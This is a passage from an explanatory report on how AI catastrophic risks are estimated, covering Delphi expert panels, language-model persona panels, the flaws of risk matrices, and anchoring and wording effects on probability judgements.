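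An analyst could use both methods by scoring experts on seed questions and weighting their second-round estimates. But the weights would then apply to estimates the experts made after reading each other's reasons. Ben, the overconfident expert in the earlier example, would get no weight under Cooke's method, but if Ann and Cara had already moved towards his 5%, their estimates would still include some of his error. Keeping the first-round answers would at least let the analyst see how far he had shifted their estimates.

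### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, applied Delphi to a much wider range of hazards. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 (79%) completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Most of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine worked at frontier AI companies.

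The study covered 24 categories of risk, from discrimination and fraud to misaligned AI. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw anonymous comments and charts of everyone's answers, with AI-written summaries.

For each category, experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels. An expert who put 15 points on the top level was estimating a 15% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. This method captures more of an expert's uncertainty than a single rating, though the number of levels can affect the answers, a problem called partition dependence.

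The definitions covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
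| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

Saeri and colleagues tested the scale with six experts before the study and raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap in the scale, so that a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level.

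The columns are also hard to treat as equivalent. Equating a $100 billion loss with a million deaths implies $100,000 per death, while US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Experts could therefore predict a "catastrophe" on financial grounds without expecting close to a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

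Experts answered for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no safeguards specific to AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the results for the five categories with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Category | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
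|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five, including environmental harm and inequality, and was at least 5% for every category. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

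The chances of catastrophe are more informative than the average scores on the 1-to-5 severity scale. The first three categories in that ranking all averaged 3.49, though their chances of catastrophe ranged from 16.6% to 21.5%. Averaging also treats the steps between scores as equal, though the scale is only ordinal.

### How to read the estimates

Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for any bias the experts share.

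The specialists may overestimate the risks. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do, and each participant rated the risks in their own field. Of the 826 people whose invitations the organisers could track, 163 took part. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those questions required about 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the figures don't directly show how much the specialists overestimate.

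Readers also cannot add the 24 percentages together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the experts did not estimate. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be about 85%, but it could be far lower because the risks may not be independent. An AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and a race between developers could make both more likely.

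The comments show that experts interpreted even the same category differently. One pointed out that the question did not specify whether to count all the harm an AI system was involved in, or only the extra harm compared with a world without it. This is the baseline problem from the ransomware example. Another counted casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine as harm from dangerous capabilities. Three rounds of comments can reveal such differences, but they improve the final figure only if the organisers then clarify the question or the experts agree on one interpretation.

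### Why a developer can still say "low"

The experts' 21.5% chance of catastrophe can be consistent with Anthropic's August 2026 rating of "low" for the risk from misalignment, because the two judgements cover different things. Anthropic's rating was mainly about two of its own models, with their safeguards, and eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. The experts considered every AI system in the world, including those that people deliberately use as weapons, and some experts counted military drones.

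The panel's 21.5% also covers five years, which is about 4.7% a year if the risk is constant. If one developer's models accounted for a fifth of that, and a tenth of the developer's share came from misalignment through the pathways it rates, the annual risk from those pathways would be about 1 in 1,000. These shares are invented, but they show how scope and period alone could explain a large difference.

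The definition of harm widens the gap further. An AI-assisted cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic on the panel's scale, whereas Anthropic was concerned with harms on the scale of a global catastrophe.

So the ratings are compatible, but either could still be wrong. Anthropic has not said whether it would call 1 in 1,000 a year "low". To compare its rating with the panel's, a developer would have to publish a probability, the period it covers and a definition of the harm.

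### Language models as panellists

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a conventional three-round Delphi study takes three or four months, and proposes using a panel of language models instead. In their cybersecurity tests, Lorenz and Fritz told a model to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona received the same evidence and gave an estimate with reasons. Another instance of the model acted as mediator and summarised the answers, and the personas then revised their estimates.

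Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's ransomware panel with GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes for about $11. At that price, a developer could repeat the exercise whenever it changed an assumption or received new evidence.

To test the panel's accuracy on questions with known answers, the researchers used three cybersecurity benchmarks (BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym) that list how often various AI agents succeed. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to predict it from the other results and descriptions of the agents. The correlation between predicted and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98 for the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other agents.

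Part of the high correlation comes from easy distinctions between types of task. BountyBench has three types, and agents succeed far more often at repairing software flaws than at finding them. Predicting the average for each type gives a correlation of 0.79 without any knowledge of the agents. Within each type, the panels' correlation was about 0.71.

The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz caution against reading the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. This is a serious weakness for risk assessment, since a developer often needs to know how bad the harm could plausibly be as well as the most likely figure.

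This test also says nothing about whether Delphi's feedback helps, because each panel answered in a single round.

For risks with no known answer, Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with human panels. On the pilot question about malware, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The models also came close to the human medians for most probabilities in the ransomware study. They diverged most on open-ended quantities. These were the final medians for an AI model able to solve the hardest benchmark task:

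| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Each total is the product of the two medians. The total number of attacks from Opus's panel is about 13 times the human experts' total and 19 times the total from GPT-5.1's panel, before counting any disagreement about success or damage. The written reasons do not explain the difference between the models, because both models' reasons include the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market. The choice of model can therefore change a risk estimate more than tenfold.

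Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about half the human median. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

A panel's success at predicting benchmark scores is only indirect evidence that it can estimate such quantities. Predicting a missing score among similar scores is mostly interpolation, whereas a developer assessing a new model has to extrapolate. On CyberGym, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen.

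Agreement with human experts has a similar limit, because nobody knows whether the experts' estimates are right. Language models learn from text that experts write, so they may repeat the experts' mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on known answers as necessary but not sufficient, since a method that passes this test could still be wrong about quantities nobody can observe.

### Conformity or learning

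Some critics of Delphi doubt that convergence is a sign of progress. Experts who learn that they are outliers may move towards the median because disagreeing is uncomfortable, or because defending an unusual answer takes more work. Sackman (1974) concluded in *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND itself, that conventional Delphi was "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique".

Dalkey had acknowledged the problem in 1967. He identified three possible causes of convergence: social pressure, information from other members, and thinking about the question again. One RAND experiment tried to separate them. A group of 23 people answered 20 almanac questions and revised their answers after feedback. A control group of 11 answered twice without feedback.

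On most questions, the control group converged about as much as the group that received feedback, and its second answers were as accurate. Much of the change between rounds therefore seems to have come from rethinking. This suggests that feedback caused less conformity than critics feared and less learning than supporters hoped. Feedback did have some effect, since the middle half of the second answers fell within the range of the first on all 20 questions in the group that received it, compared with 13 in the control group.

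The 1968 experiments offer some evidence of learning. People changed their answers more between rounds if they started further from the group's median, as conformity would predict, but also if they started further from the true answer, which they did not know. A plausible explanation is that people with better information were more willing to keep their original answers.

Panelists can still abandon a correct answer to conform, as one did in a panel run by Lorenz and Fritz. The question was about the average ransom, and the briefing gave both a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. Four of the five Opus personas multiplied the two and first answered about $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after seeing the mediator's summary. It explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate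 downward." In GPT-5.1's panel, the one persona that read the question as intended kept its answer and explained why the others were lower.

Language models may be more prone than people to move towards the panel's average. About half of the models' written reasons mentioned the average or other feedback, compared with fewer than 1% of the human experts' reasons. But the human experts also moved towards the average without mentioning it, so a facilitator cannot detect conformity just by reading the reasons.

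Convergence is particularly weak evidence when all the panellists run on the same model. In the ransomware study, the average difference between personas on one model fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5 after feedback, but estimates from the same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. A developer would learn more about its uncertainty by comparing models or looking at the first-round spread than by noting that five personas agreed.

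Organisers can best answer the critics by changing how they run and report a panel. They can require a reason for every revision and tell experts that they may keep an unusual answer. They can stop early, since in one RAND experiment the second-round answers were more accurate than those from the fourth and final round. They can also publish the first and last rounds side by side, so that readers can see whether a minority view disappeared and what argument, if any, led experts to drop it.

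Organisers could also test for conformity by showing half of a panel only the other experts' reasons and the other half only their numbers. If the experts who saw only numbers converged just as much, shared arguments would be a poor explanation for the agreement.

Publishing the first round also shows readers how closely the panelists agreed before they saw each other's answers. Dalkey found that the average error on almanac questions rose in proportion to the spread of first-round answers, so close agreement at that stage is a reason for some confidence. Agreement after feedback is weaker evidence, because the feedback may have produced it. Even in the first round, the errors were larger than random differences between people would explain, which suggests that people in the groups also shared a bias.

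After three rounds, the 272 experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for hazards with no historical record, such as misalignment. Pressure to conform had therefore not eliminated disagreement. Some experts explained why they had changed their minds. One raised their estimates for competition between developers after reading comments that traced severe harms to companies cutting corners on safety.

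## How categories compress and reorder risks

Turning an estimate into a category loses some detail. Supporters of risk matrices accept this in exchange for speed and a shared vocabulary. Critics reply that two risks in the same category can differ a thousandfold, and that categories can lead a manager to tackle the smaller risk first.

### Four hazards on one grid

Suppose a developer rates AI hazards on a five-by-five matrix. Its likelihood levels are under 1%, 1–10%, 10–30%, 30–60% and over 60%. Its top severity level is "over 1 million deaths", as in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, and level 4 covers mass casualties up to that figure. The developer multiplies the two levels to get a score. Four invented hazards come out as follows:

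| Hazard | Estimate | Likelihood × severity | Score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2% chance of 1.1 million deaths | 2 × 5 | 10 | 22,000 |
| F | 2% chance of 1 billion deaths | 2 × 5 | 10 | 20 million |
| G | 15% chance of 900,000 deaths | 3 × 4 | 12 | 135,000 |
| H | 9% chance of 1 billion deaths | 2 × 5 | 10 | 90 million |

E and F share a cell, although F's expected deaths are about 900 times higher. This loss of information is called range compression. The same cell would also include a 1% chance of just over a million deaths and a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and the expected deaths of those two risks differ by a factor of about 80,000.

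G outranks H by 12 to 10, although H's expected deaths are about 670 times higher. This happens because increasing the probability from 9% to 15% raises the likelihood level by one, while increasing the deaths from 1.1 million to 1 billion doesn't change the score. A decision-maker who wants larger accidents to be disproportionately rare would object to this ranking even more than one who looks only at expected deaths.

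Compression also affects how a developer spends its safety budget. Halving the likelihood of E would prevent 11,000 expected deaths, and cutting the likelihood of F by a hundredth would prevent 200,000. Neither change would move the hazard out of its cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, concludes that effective resource allocation cannot be based on a matrix's categories.

Some matrices proposed for AI start their top severity level much lower. An example in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), which also multiplies likelihood by severity, starts its highest severity level at one death or $10 million of damage. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) cites a matrix for AI's risks to society in which a death counts as "catastrophic".

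Official matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells a case that Cox and colleagues based on 882C, an older edition of the US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as Frequent, and the larger single spill gets the higher severity, so the weekly leak rates High and the hourly one Medium. But the hourly leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. The order is reversed because "Frequent" has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week get the same frequency rating as one.

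### Cox's conditions for a coherent matrix

According to Cox, typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Cox therefore asked what a matrix needs to get at least the extreme cases right. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. Green marks the lowest risk level and red the highest.

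The first condition, weak consistency, requires every point in a red cell to represent a larger risk than every point in a green cell. This rules out many designs, because it means that red and green cells cannot share an edge. Points of equal risk lie on downward-sloping curves. For example, 0.1 × 0.8, 0.2 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.1 all equal 0.08. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a curve of equal risk would cross any edge between a red cell and a green one. Some points in the green cell would then lie above the curve and represent a larger risk than points in the red cell that lie below it.

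A red cell also cannot appear in the row for the lowest likelihood or the column for the lowest severity, because those cells include risks close to zero. A matrix that satisfies weak consistency must have at least three colours.

The second condition, betweenness, requires a hazard whose likelihood and severity both rise gradually to pass through an intermediate colour between green and red. No two-by-two matrix can meet it.

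The third condition is consistent colouring, which ideally means that equal risks always get the same colour. A grid cannot achieve this because its edges never follow the curves of equal risk, so Cox applies the rule only to red and green. Roughly, a cell is red if its risks are as high as those in other red cells and none is as low as a risk in a green cell. The rule for green mirrors this.

Together, the three conditions require every cell in the lowest row and lowest column to be green and rule out red in the next row and column. With three colours, a three-by-three matrix has only one valid pattern, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with seven green, five yellow and four red.

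This result is awkward for rating catastrophes, because a hazard in the lowest likelihood band must be green however severe it is. On the developer's grid, that band includes a 0.9% chance of a billion deaths. The current US military standard rates an Improbable but Catastrophic hazard Medium, which avoids this outcome but breaks Cox's pattern.

An open-ended severity scale creates a further problem, since Cox's proof assumes that severity has a maximum. Without one, the cell for the lowest likelihood and highest severity contains risks larger than some in the red cells, so under weak consistency the cell can be neither green nor red and must be yellow. A one-in-a-billion chance of 1.1 million deaths would get the same colour as a 0.9% chance of a billion deaths.

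### When a matrix does worse than a coin toss

Cox also constructed a case in which a matrix is "worse than useless". Take a two-by-two grid that splits both axes at 0.5. It rates a hazard "high" if both values are above 0.5, "low" if both are below, and "medium" otherwise. Now suppose that more likely hazards are always less severe, according to this rule:

severity = 0.75 − likelihood

Here, every hazard rated "medium" has a smaller risk than every hazard rated "low". A hazard rates "low" only if its likelihood is between 0.25 and 0.5, which puts its severity in the same range. Its risk is then at least 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and reaches about 0.141 when both values are 0.375. A hazard outside that range rates "medium", and its risk is always below 0.125. With a likelihood of 0.1, for instance, the severity is 0.65 and the risk is 0.065.

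If likelihoods are spread evenly from 0 to 0.75, two thirds of the hazards are rated "medium" and one third "low". A manager who compares two randomly chosen hazards by their ratings, and tosses a coin when the ratings match, would identify the larger risk 28% of the time. Tossing a coin for every pair would identify it 50% of the time.

Problems start when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, as they often are. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that risk management tends to produce this correlation by making the most serious events rarer. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* describes the same pattern as common in terrorism, which matters for AI because several hazards that developers track involve deliberate attacks.

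But Cox's result requires more than a negative correlation. Severity must also grow too slowly to make up for the fall in likelihood, and catastrophic hazards can differ in severity by much more than this. If an event that kills a billion people is a hundred times less likely than one that kills a million, it still has ten times the expected deaths. A matrix should rate the rarer event higher, and the greater danger is that it can't because its top severity level is broad enough to include both.

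### Rankings that depend on arbitrary choices

In 2013, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined how the oil and gas industry uses risk matrices. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their paper in the industry magazine JPT, reports that they found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. They selected 30 papers that recommended a matrix and showed one in use. A higher score meant a greater likelihood or severity in 25 of these papers, while a lower score did in the other five.

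Reversing the direction of the numbering can change the ranking when someone multiplies the scores. If the fictional developer renumbers its levels so that 1 is the worst, G's levels become 3 and 2, with a product of 6, and H's become 4 and 1, with a product of 4. A lower product now means a higher risk, so H moves ahead of G.

That happens to be the right order, but reverse numbering is no more reliable in general. It would put a 9% chance of 1.1 million deaths ahead of G, which has more expected deaths. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from a talk by Bratvold in which "severe losses" ranked above a blowout until the scoring was reversed.

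The boundaries between categories are also arbitrary. Thomas and colleagues varied them with a multiplier that set where each band began and ended. The ranking of risks changed with the multiplier, except where consequences had ascending scores. On the developer's grid, the boundary between the second and third likelihood levels is 10%, a figure the developer had no scientific reason to choose. Lowering it to 8% would raise H's score from 10 to 15 and put it ahead of G, even though neither hazard would have changed.

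Some severity scales in the oil industry also have open-ended top levels. JPT describes one on which any loss above $20 million is "catastrophic". That scale would give the same severity score to a loss just over $20 million and a loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

### What logarithmic steps cure

The usual remedy is a logarithmic scale with constant steps, typically tenfold, which supporters of defined scales favour. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) uses a hypothetical example to argue that a logarithmic matrix is better at separating hazards whose risks differ greatly in size. In the logarithmic grid that the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes, lines of equal risk run diagonally, and risks within one cell can differ by a factor of 100. A shipping matrix in the same guidance adds the likelihood and severity levels together, which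 the tenfold steps allow.

Suppose a hazard's likelihood lies between 10^*i* and 10^(*i*+1), and its severity between 10^*j* and 10^(*j*+1). If its score is *k* = *i* + *j*, its risk lies between 10^*k* and 10^(*k*+2). A hazard that scores one point more than another can still be the smaller risk, but by less than a factor of ten. If the scores are two or more points apart, the hazard with the higher score is always the larger risk.

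To rate the four hazards this way, number the severity levels from 1 for 1–10 deaths up to 10 for 1–10 billion, and let likelihood level 1 be 0.01–0.1%, level 2 be 0.1–1%, level 3 be 1–10% and level 4 be 10–100%:

| Hazard | Expected deaths | Old score | Sum of logarithmic levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 22,000 | 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| F | 20 million | 10 | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| G | 135,000 | 12 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
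| H | 90 million | 10 | 3 + 10 = 13 |

F and H now rank three points above E and G. This improvement depends on adding the levels. If we multiplied them, G would score 24 and a 0.5% chance of 2 billion deaths would score only 20, despite having about 74 times G's expected deaths.

Logarithmic scales are easy to misread, even for professionals. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary scales. In their own second experiment, each level of a scale stood for a fivefold increase. Participants who saw the levels numbered from 1 to 5 averaged 7.6 out of 18 on questions comparing risks, while those who saw them labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4. A developer can use the level numbers for its calculations, but should therefore print the actual quantities on the grid.

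Some faults remain after the change of scale. A colour normally covers several cells, so risks within one colour can differ by much more than a factor of 100. Boundaries still matter for hazards close to them. A matrix also rates hazards one at a time, so it cannot show whether fifty "low" risks add up to an unacceptable total. If experts' estimates of a likelihood differ by a factor of 100, their range covers at least three rows. The Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars on the grid in such cases.

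### How often the bad cases arise

Few researchers have checked how often real hazards trigger these faults. Vatanpour and colleagues did so for 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. They took frequencies from public health reports, assigned severity values from 10 to 100,000 by judgement, and put both on logarithmic scales. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), which is the condition Cox warned about.

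Even so, no infection rated "medium" had a lower calculated risk than one rated "low". The researchers produced reversals only by adding four hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated "medium" with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was rated "low". Range compression was already present in the real data, where risks within the "low" category ranged from 0.003 to 3. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

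This result is somewhat reassuring about reversals on a logarithmic matrix, but it comes from one small set of hazards, none of which reached the higher risk categories. It provides little evidence about hazards whose severity nobody has observed.

Defenders of matrices also object to the critics' choice of examples. Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, notes that Cox recommended using matrices with caution rather than abandoning them, and considers the only consequence table in Cox's paper a poor example. This objection is fair for the two-by-two case, which an organisation can avoid by using a finer grid, but not for compression, which affects any grid with broad categories.

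### Using a matrix only for screening

The Ministry of Defence recommends matrices for a first sift of safety issues early in a project. It advises against using a matrix to check whether a system meets a numerical risk limit, or relying on one alone for complex or high-consequence issues.

Screening can tolerate a lot of imprecision, because the serious mistake is to set aside a large risk, and a developer can guard against that with a margin. If its limit is 1,000 expected deaths, a developer using a logarithmic grid that adds levels can study every hazard whose cell could contain a risk above 1,000 and set aside the rest. It would then miss nothing above the limit, provided that the initial ratings were correct, but it would waste some effort on hazards with as few as 100 expected deaths.

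Another modest use of a risk matrix is to show how much an operator must reduce a risk. In one matrix for industrial accidents from *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices* (Baybutt, 2015), the number in each cell is how many tenfold reductions the operator must make. An accident that could kill up to 1,000 people and might happen once a century gets a 6, so the operator must make it a million times less likely. A manager can act on that number without comparing it with any other hazard's score.

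Staff can also spend too long on the rating itself. Wolters Kluwer, an information services company, argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping accident scenarios and checking that the critical controls work.

For a frontier developer, though, most of the difficult assessment remains after screening. A matrix could help the developer sort hundreds of reported jailbreaks or minor failures. But nearly all the hazards that safety frameworks exist to address have a possible outcome in the top severity level, so sensible screening would send nearly all of them for closer study.

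### The open-ended top level

The guarantees of a logarithmic scale hold only for cells bounded on every side. If the top level is "over 1 million deaths", the hazards within it can differ by a factor of thousands, even if each lower level spans only a factor of ten.

The fix is easy for deaths among people now alive, because the world's population sets a maximum and four tenfold levels cover everything from 1 million to 10 billion. Someone who also counts the loss of future generations would need to put extinction in its own level and say how much worse it is than the level below.

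Another option is to widen the steps between severity levels as harm increases. Wisakanto and colleagues define six levels of harm, the last of which is global catastrophe. Their formula multiplies successive Fibonacci numbers, so the second level is 34 times the first, and the multiples for later levels are 55, 89, 144 and 233. This covers an enormous range with few categories, but two hazards in the same upper level can differ more than a hundredfold in severity alone.

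Harms other than deaths are harder to sort into severity levels. Saeri and colleagues put permanent authoritarian rule in their top level alongside 1 million deaths, but suggest it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Their experts gave a probability for each level instead of choosing one level. This avoids compressing likelihood, but each level still compresses severity. For example, the 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would mean about 240,000 expected deaths if a typical catastrophe killed 1.1 million people, and 215 million if it killed a billion.

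The bottom likelihood level is also open-ended, since "under 1%" covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion. A developer that thinks catastrophe is unlikely but possible will put its most serious hazards in the cell for lowest likelihood and highest severity, which is the least informative on the grid because both scales are open-ended there.

A developer can avoid this corner by asking experts for the chance that deaths exceed each of several thresholds. Suppose they answer as follows:

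| Deaths exceed | Probability | Minimum contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.5% × 1 million = 15,000 |
| 10 million | 0.5% | 0.3% × 10 million = 30,000 |
| 100 million | 0.2% | 0.1% × 100 million = 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% × 1 billion = 1 million |

Each row counts only outcomes between its threshold and the next. The rows total at least 1.1 million expected deaths, 87% of them from the last row. A matrix with a single top level would record only the 2%.

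Experts are also least able to support the answers in the last row. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* warns that the ultimate catastrophic risks may be extremely hard to evaluate, and suggests that companies could use a matrix to rate the sources of those risks instead. A developer might find it easier to judge how likely someone is to steal its model than how many people would die as a result. But it cannot rate the theft's severity without some view of what the thief could do with the model, so the rating still depends on the uncertain estimate of catastrophic harm.

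## How the form of a question moves the answer

Asking experts for probabilities instead of categories avoids much of this loss of information, but only if they already have probabilities in mind. Someone asked about an event that has never happened may not, and may work out a number from whatever the question supplies. A figure in the briefing, a word such as "unlikely" or the number of boxes on the form can then shift the answer, so a structured method partly creates the beliefs it records.

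*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to turn expert opinion into probabilities, lists four biases that the statistician Anthony O'Hagan considers most relevant. Two of them, anchoring and spreading probability too evenly, depend directly on how someone asks the question. The other two are overconfidence and availability (judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind).

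### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they saw earlier, even when that number is irrelevant. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, and it stopped at 10 or 65. The participant said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

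One common measure is the anchoring index:

(typical answer after the high anchor − typical answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means answers moved as far as the anchor did. For the wheel, the index is 20/55, or 0.36. Anchoring is among the more reliable findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated four anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and found average effects of roughly 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations.

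Anchoring affects professionals too. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents tour a house and value it. The agents' information packs differed only in the asking price and figures derived from it. Joyce and Biddle (1981) studied a question closer to risk assessment in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*. They asked some auditors whether serious fraud by executives occurred at more than 10 in 1,000 companies, and others whether it occurred at more than 200 in 1,000, then asked both groups for an estimate.

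| Participants | Low anchor and typical answer | High anchor and typical answer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman's participants | 10%, then 25% | 65%, then 45% | 0.36 |
| Estate agents | $65,900, then $67,811 | $83,900, then $75,190 | 0.41 |
| Auditors | 10 in 1,000, then 16.5 | 200 in 1,000, then 43.1 | 0.14 |

The auditors have the lowest index but the largest proportional change, since their estimate was 2.6 times as high with the higher anchor. For a rare event, even weak anchoring towards a high number can greatly change the expected harm.

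Warning people about anchoring does not reliably protect them from it, as Wilson and colleagues found in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996). Asking them why the anchor might be wrong works better. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer mentioned a price to car experts and asked them to value the car. The price still influenced experts who first had to say why it might be wrong, but much less than it influenced the others. IDEA's four-step question has a similar purpose, but the first value an expert writes down could become an anchor.

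### Baselines, old ratings and group feedback

A panel on AI risk cannot avoid every anchor, because experts need a baseline to estimate uplift. SaferAI's pilot gave them a baseline success rate of 25%. A well-supported baseline should influence their answers, so an answer close to it is not in itself a sign of bias. But a poor baseline may influence them just as much. If the true figure was 10%, experts who started at 25% and adjusted upwards probably gave estimates that were too high at every later step.

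An organiser could measure this by asking half the panel to estimate the success rate with AI before seeing any baseline, and the other half after seeing one. If only the second group's answers clustered around the baseline, much of the apparent agreement would have come from the briefing. The organiser could also calculate an anchoring index by showing two groups different published baselines.

Last year's rating can act in the same way. An assessor who starts from the previous label is likely to ask whether enough has changed to justify a new one, rather than how large the risk is. If the risk grows in small steps, the label could then stay the same for too long. Nobody has shown that this happened with Anthropic's ratings of misalignment. The company could check by having a second team rate the same evidence without seeing the earlier ratings.

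Delphi panels supply anchors by design. In the 272-expert study, Saeri and colleagues showed participants histograms of the group's answers and filled in each person's earlier answers to save effort. The histograms pull experts towards the group, while the pre-filled answers make it easiest to change nothing, which preserves minority views but also early mistakes.

Saeri and colleagues did try to avoid anchoring elsewhere. They described the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario in one short sentence because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, might have influenced the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

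### What "unlikely" means

Wording can shift answers even when it includes no numbers. In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant. Although they had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, he wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

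Official definitions have not settled the matter, because organisations define the same word differently:

| Source | Meaning of "unlikely" |
|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 20–45% |
| UN climate panel | 0–33% |
| Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 | Under 50% |

A 10% chance is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst. The analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", but the climate scientist would not.

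Experiments by Budescu, Wintle and their colleagues showed that readers also interpret probability phrases in their own ways. Even with the official range printed beside the phrase, a third of interpretations did not match it.

These experiments tested readers, but experts also have to read the options on a form. If the form offers "unlikely" and "very unlikely", two experts who both believe the chance is 10% may tick different boxes. A panel can avoid this problem by asking for a percentage. If it must use words, it should print the percentage range next to each option.

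### Partition dependence

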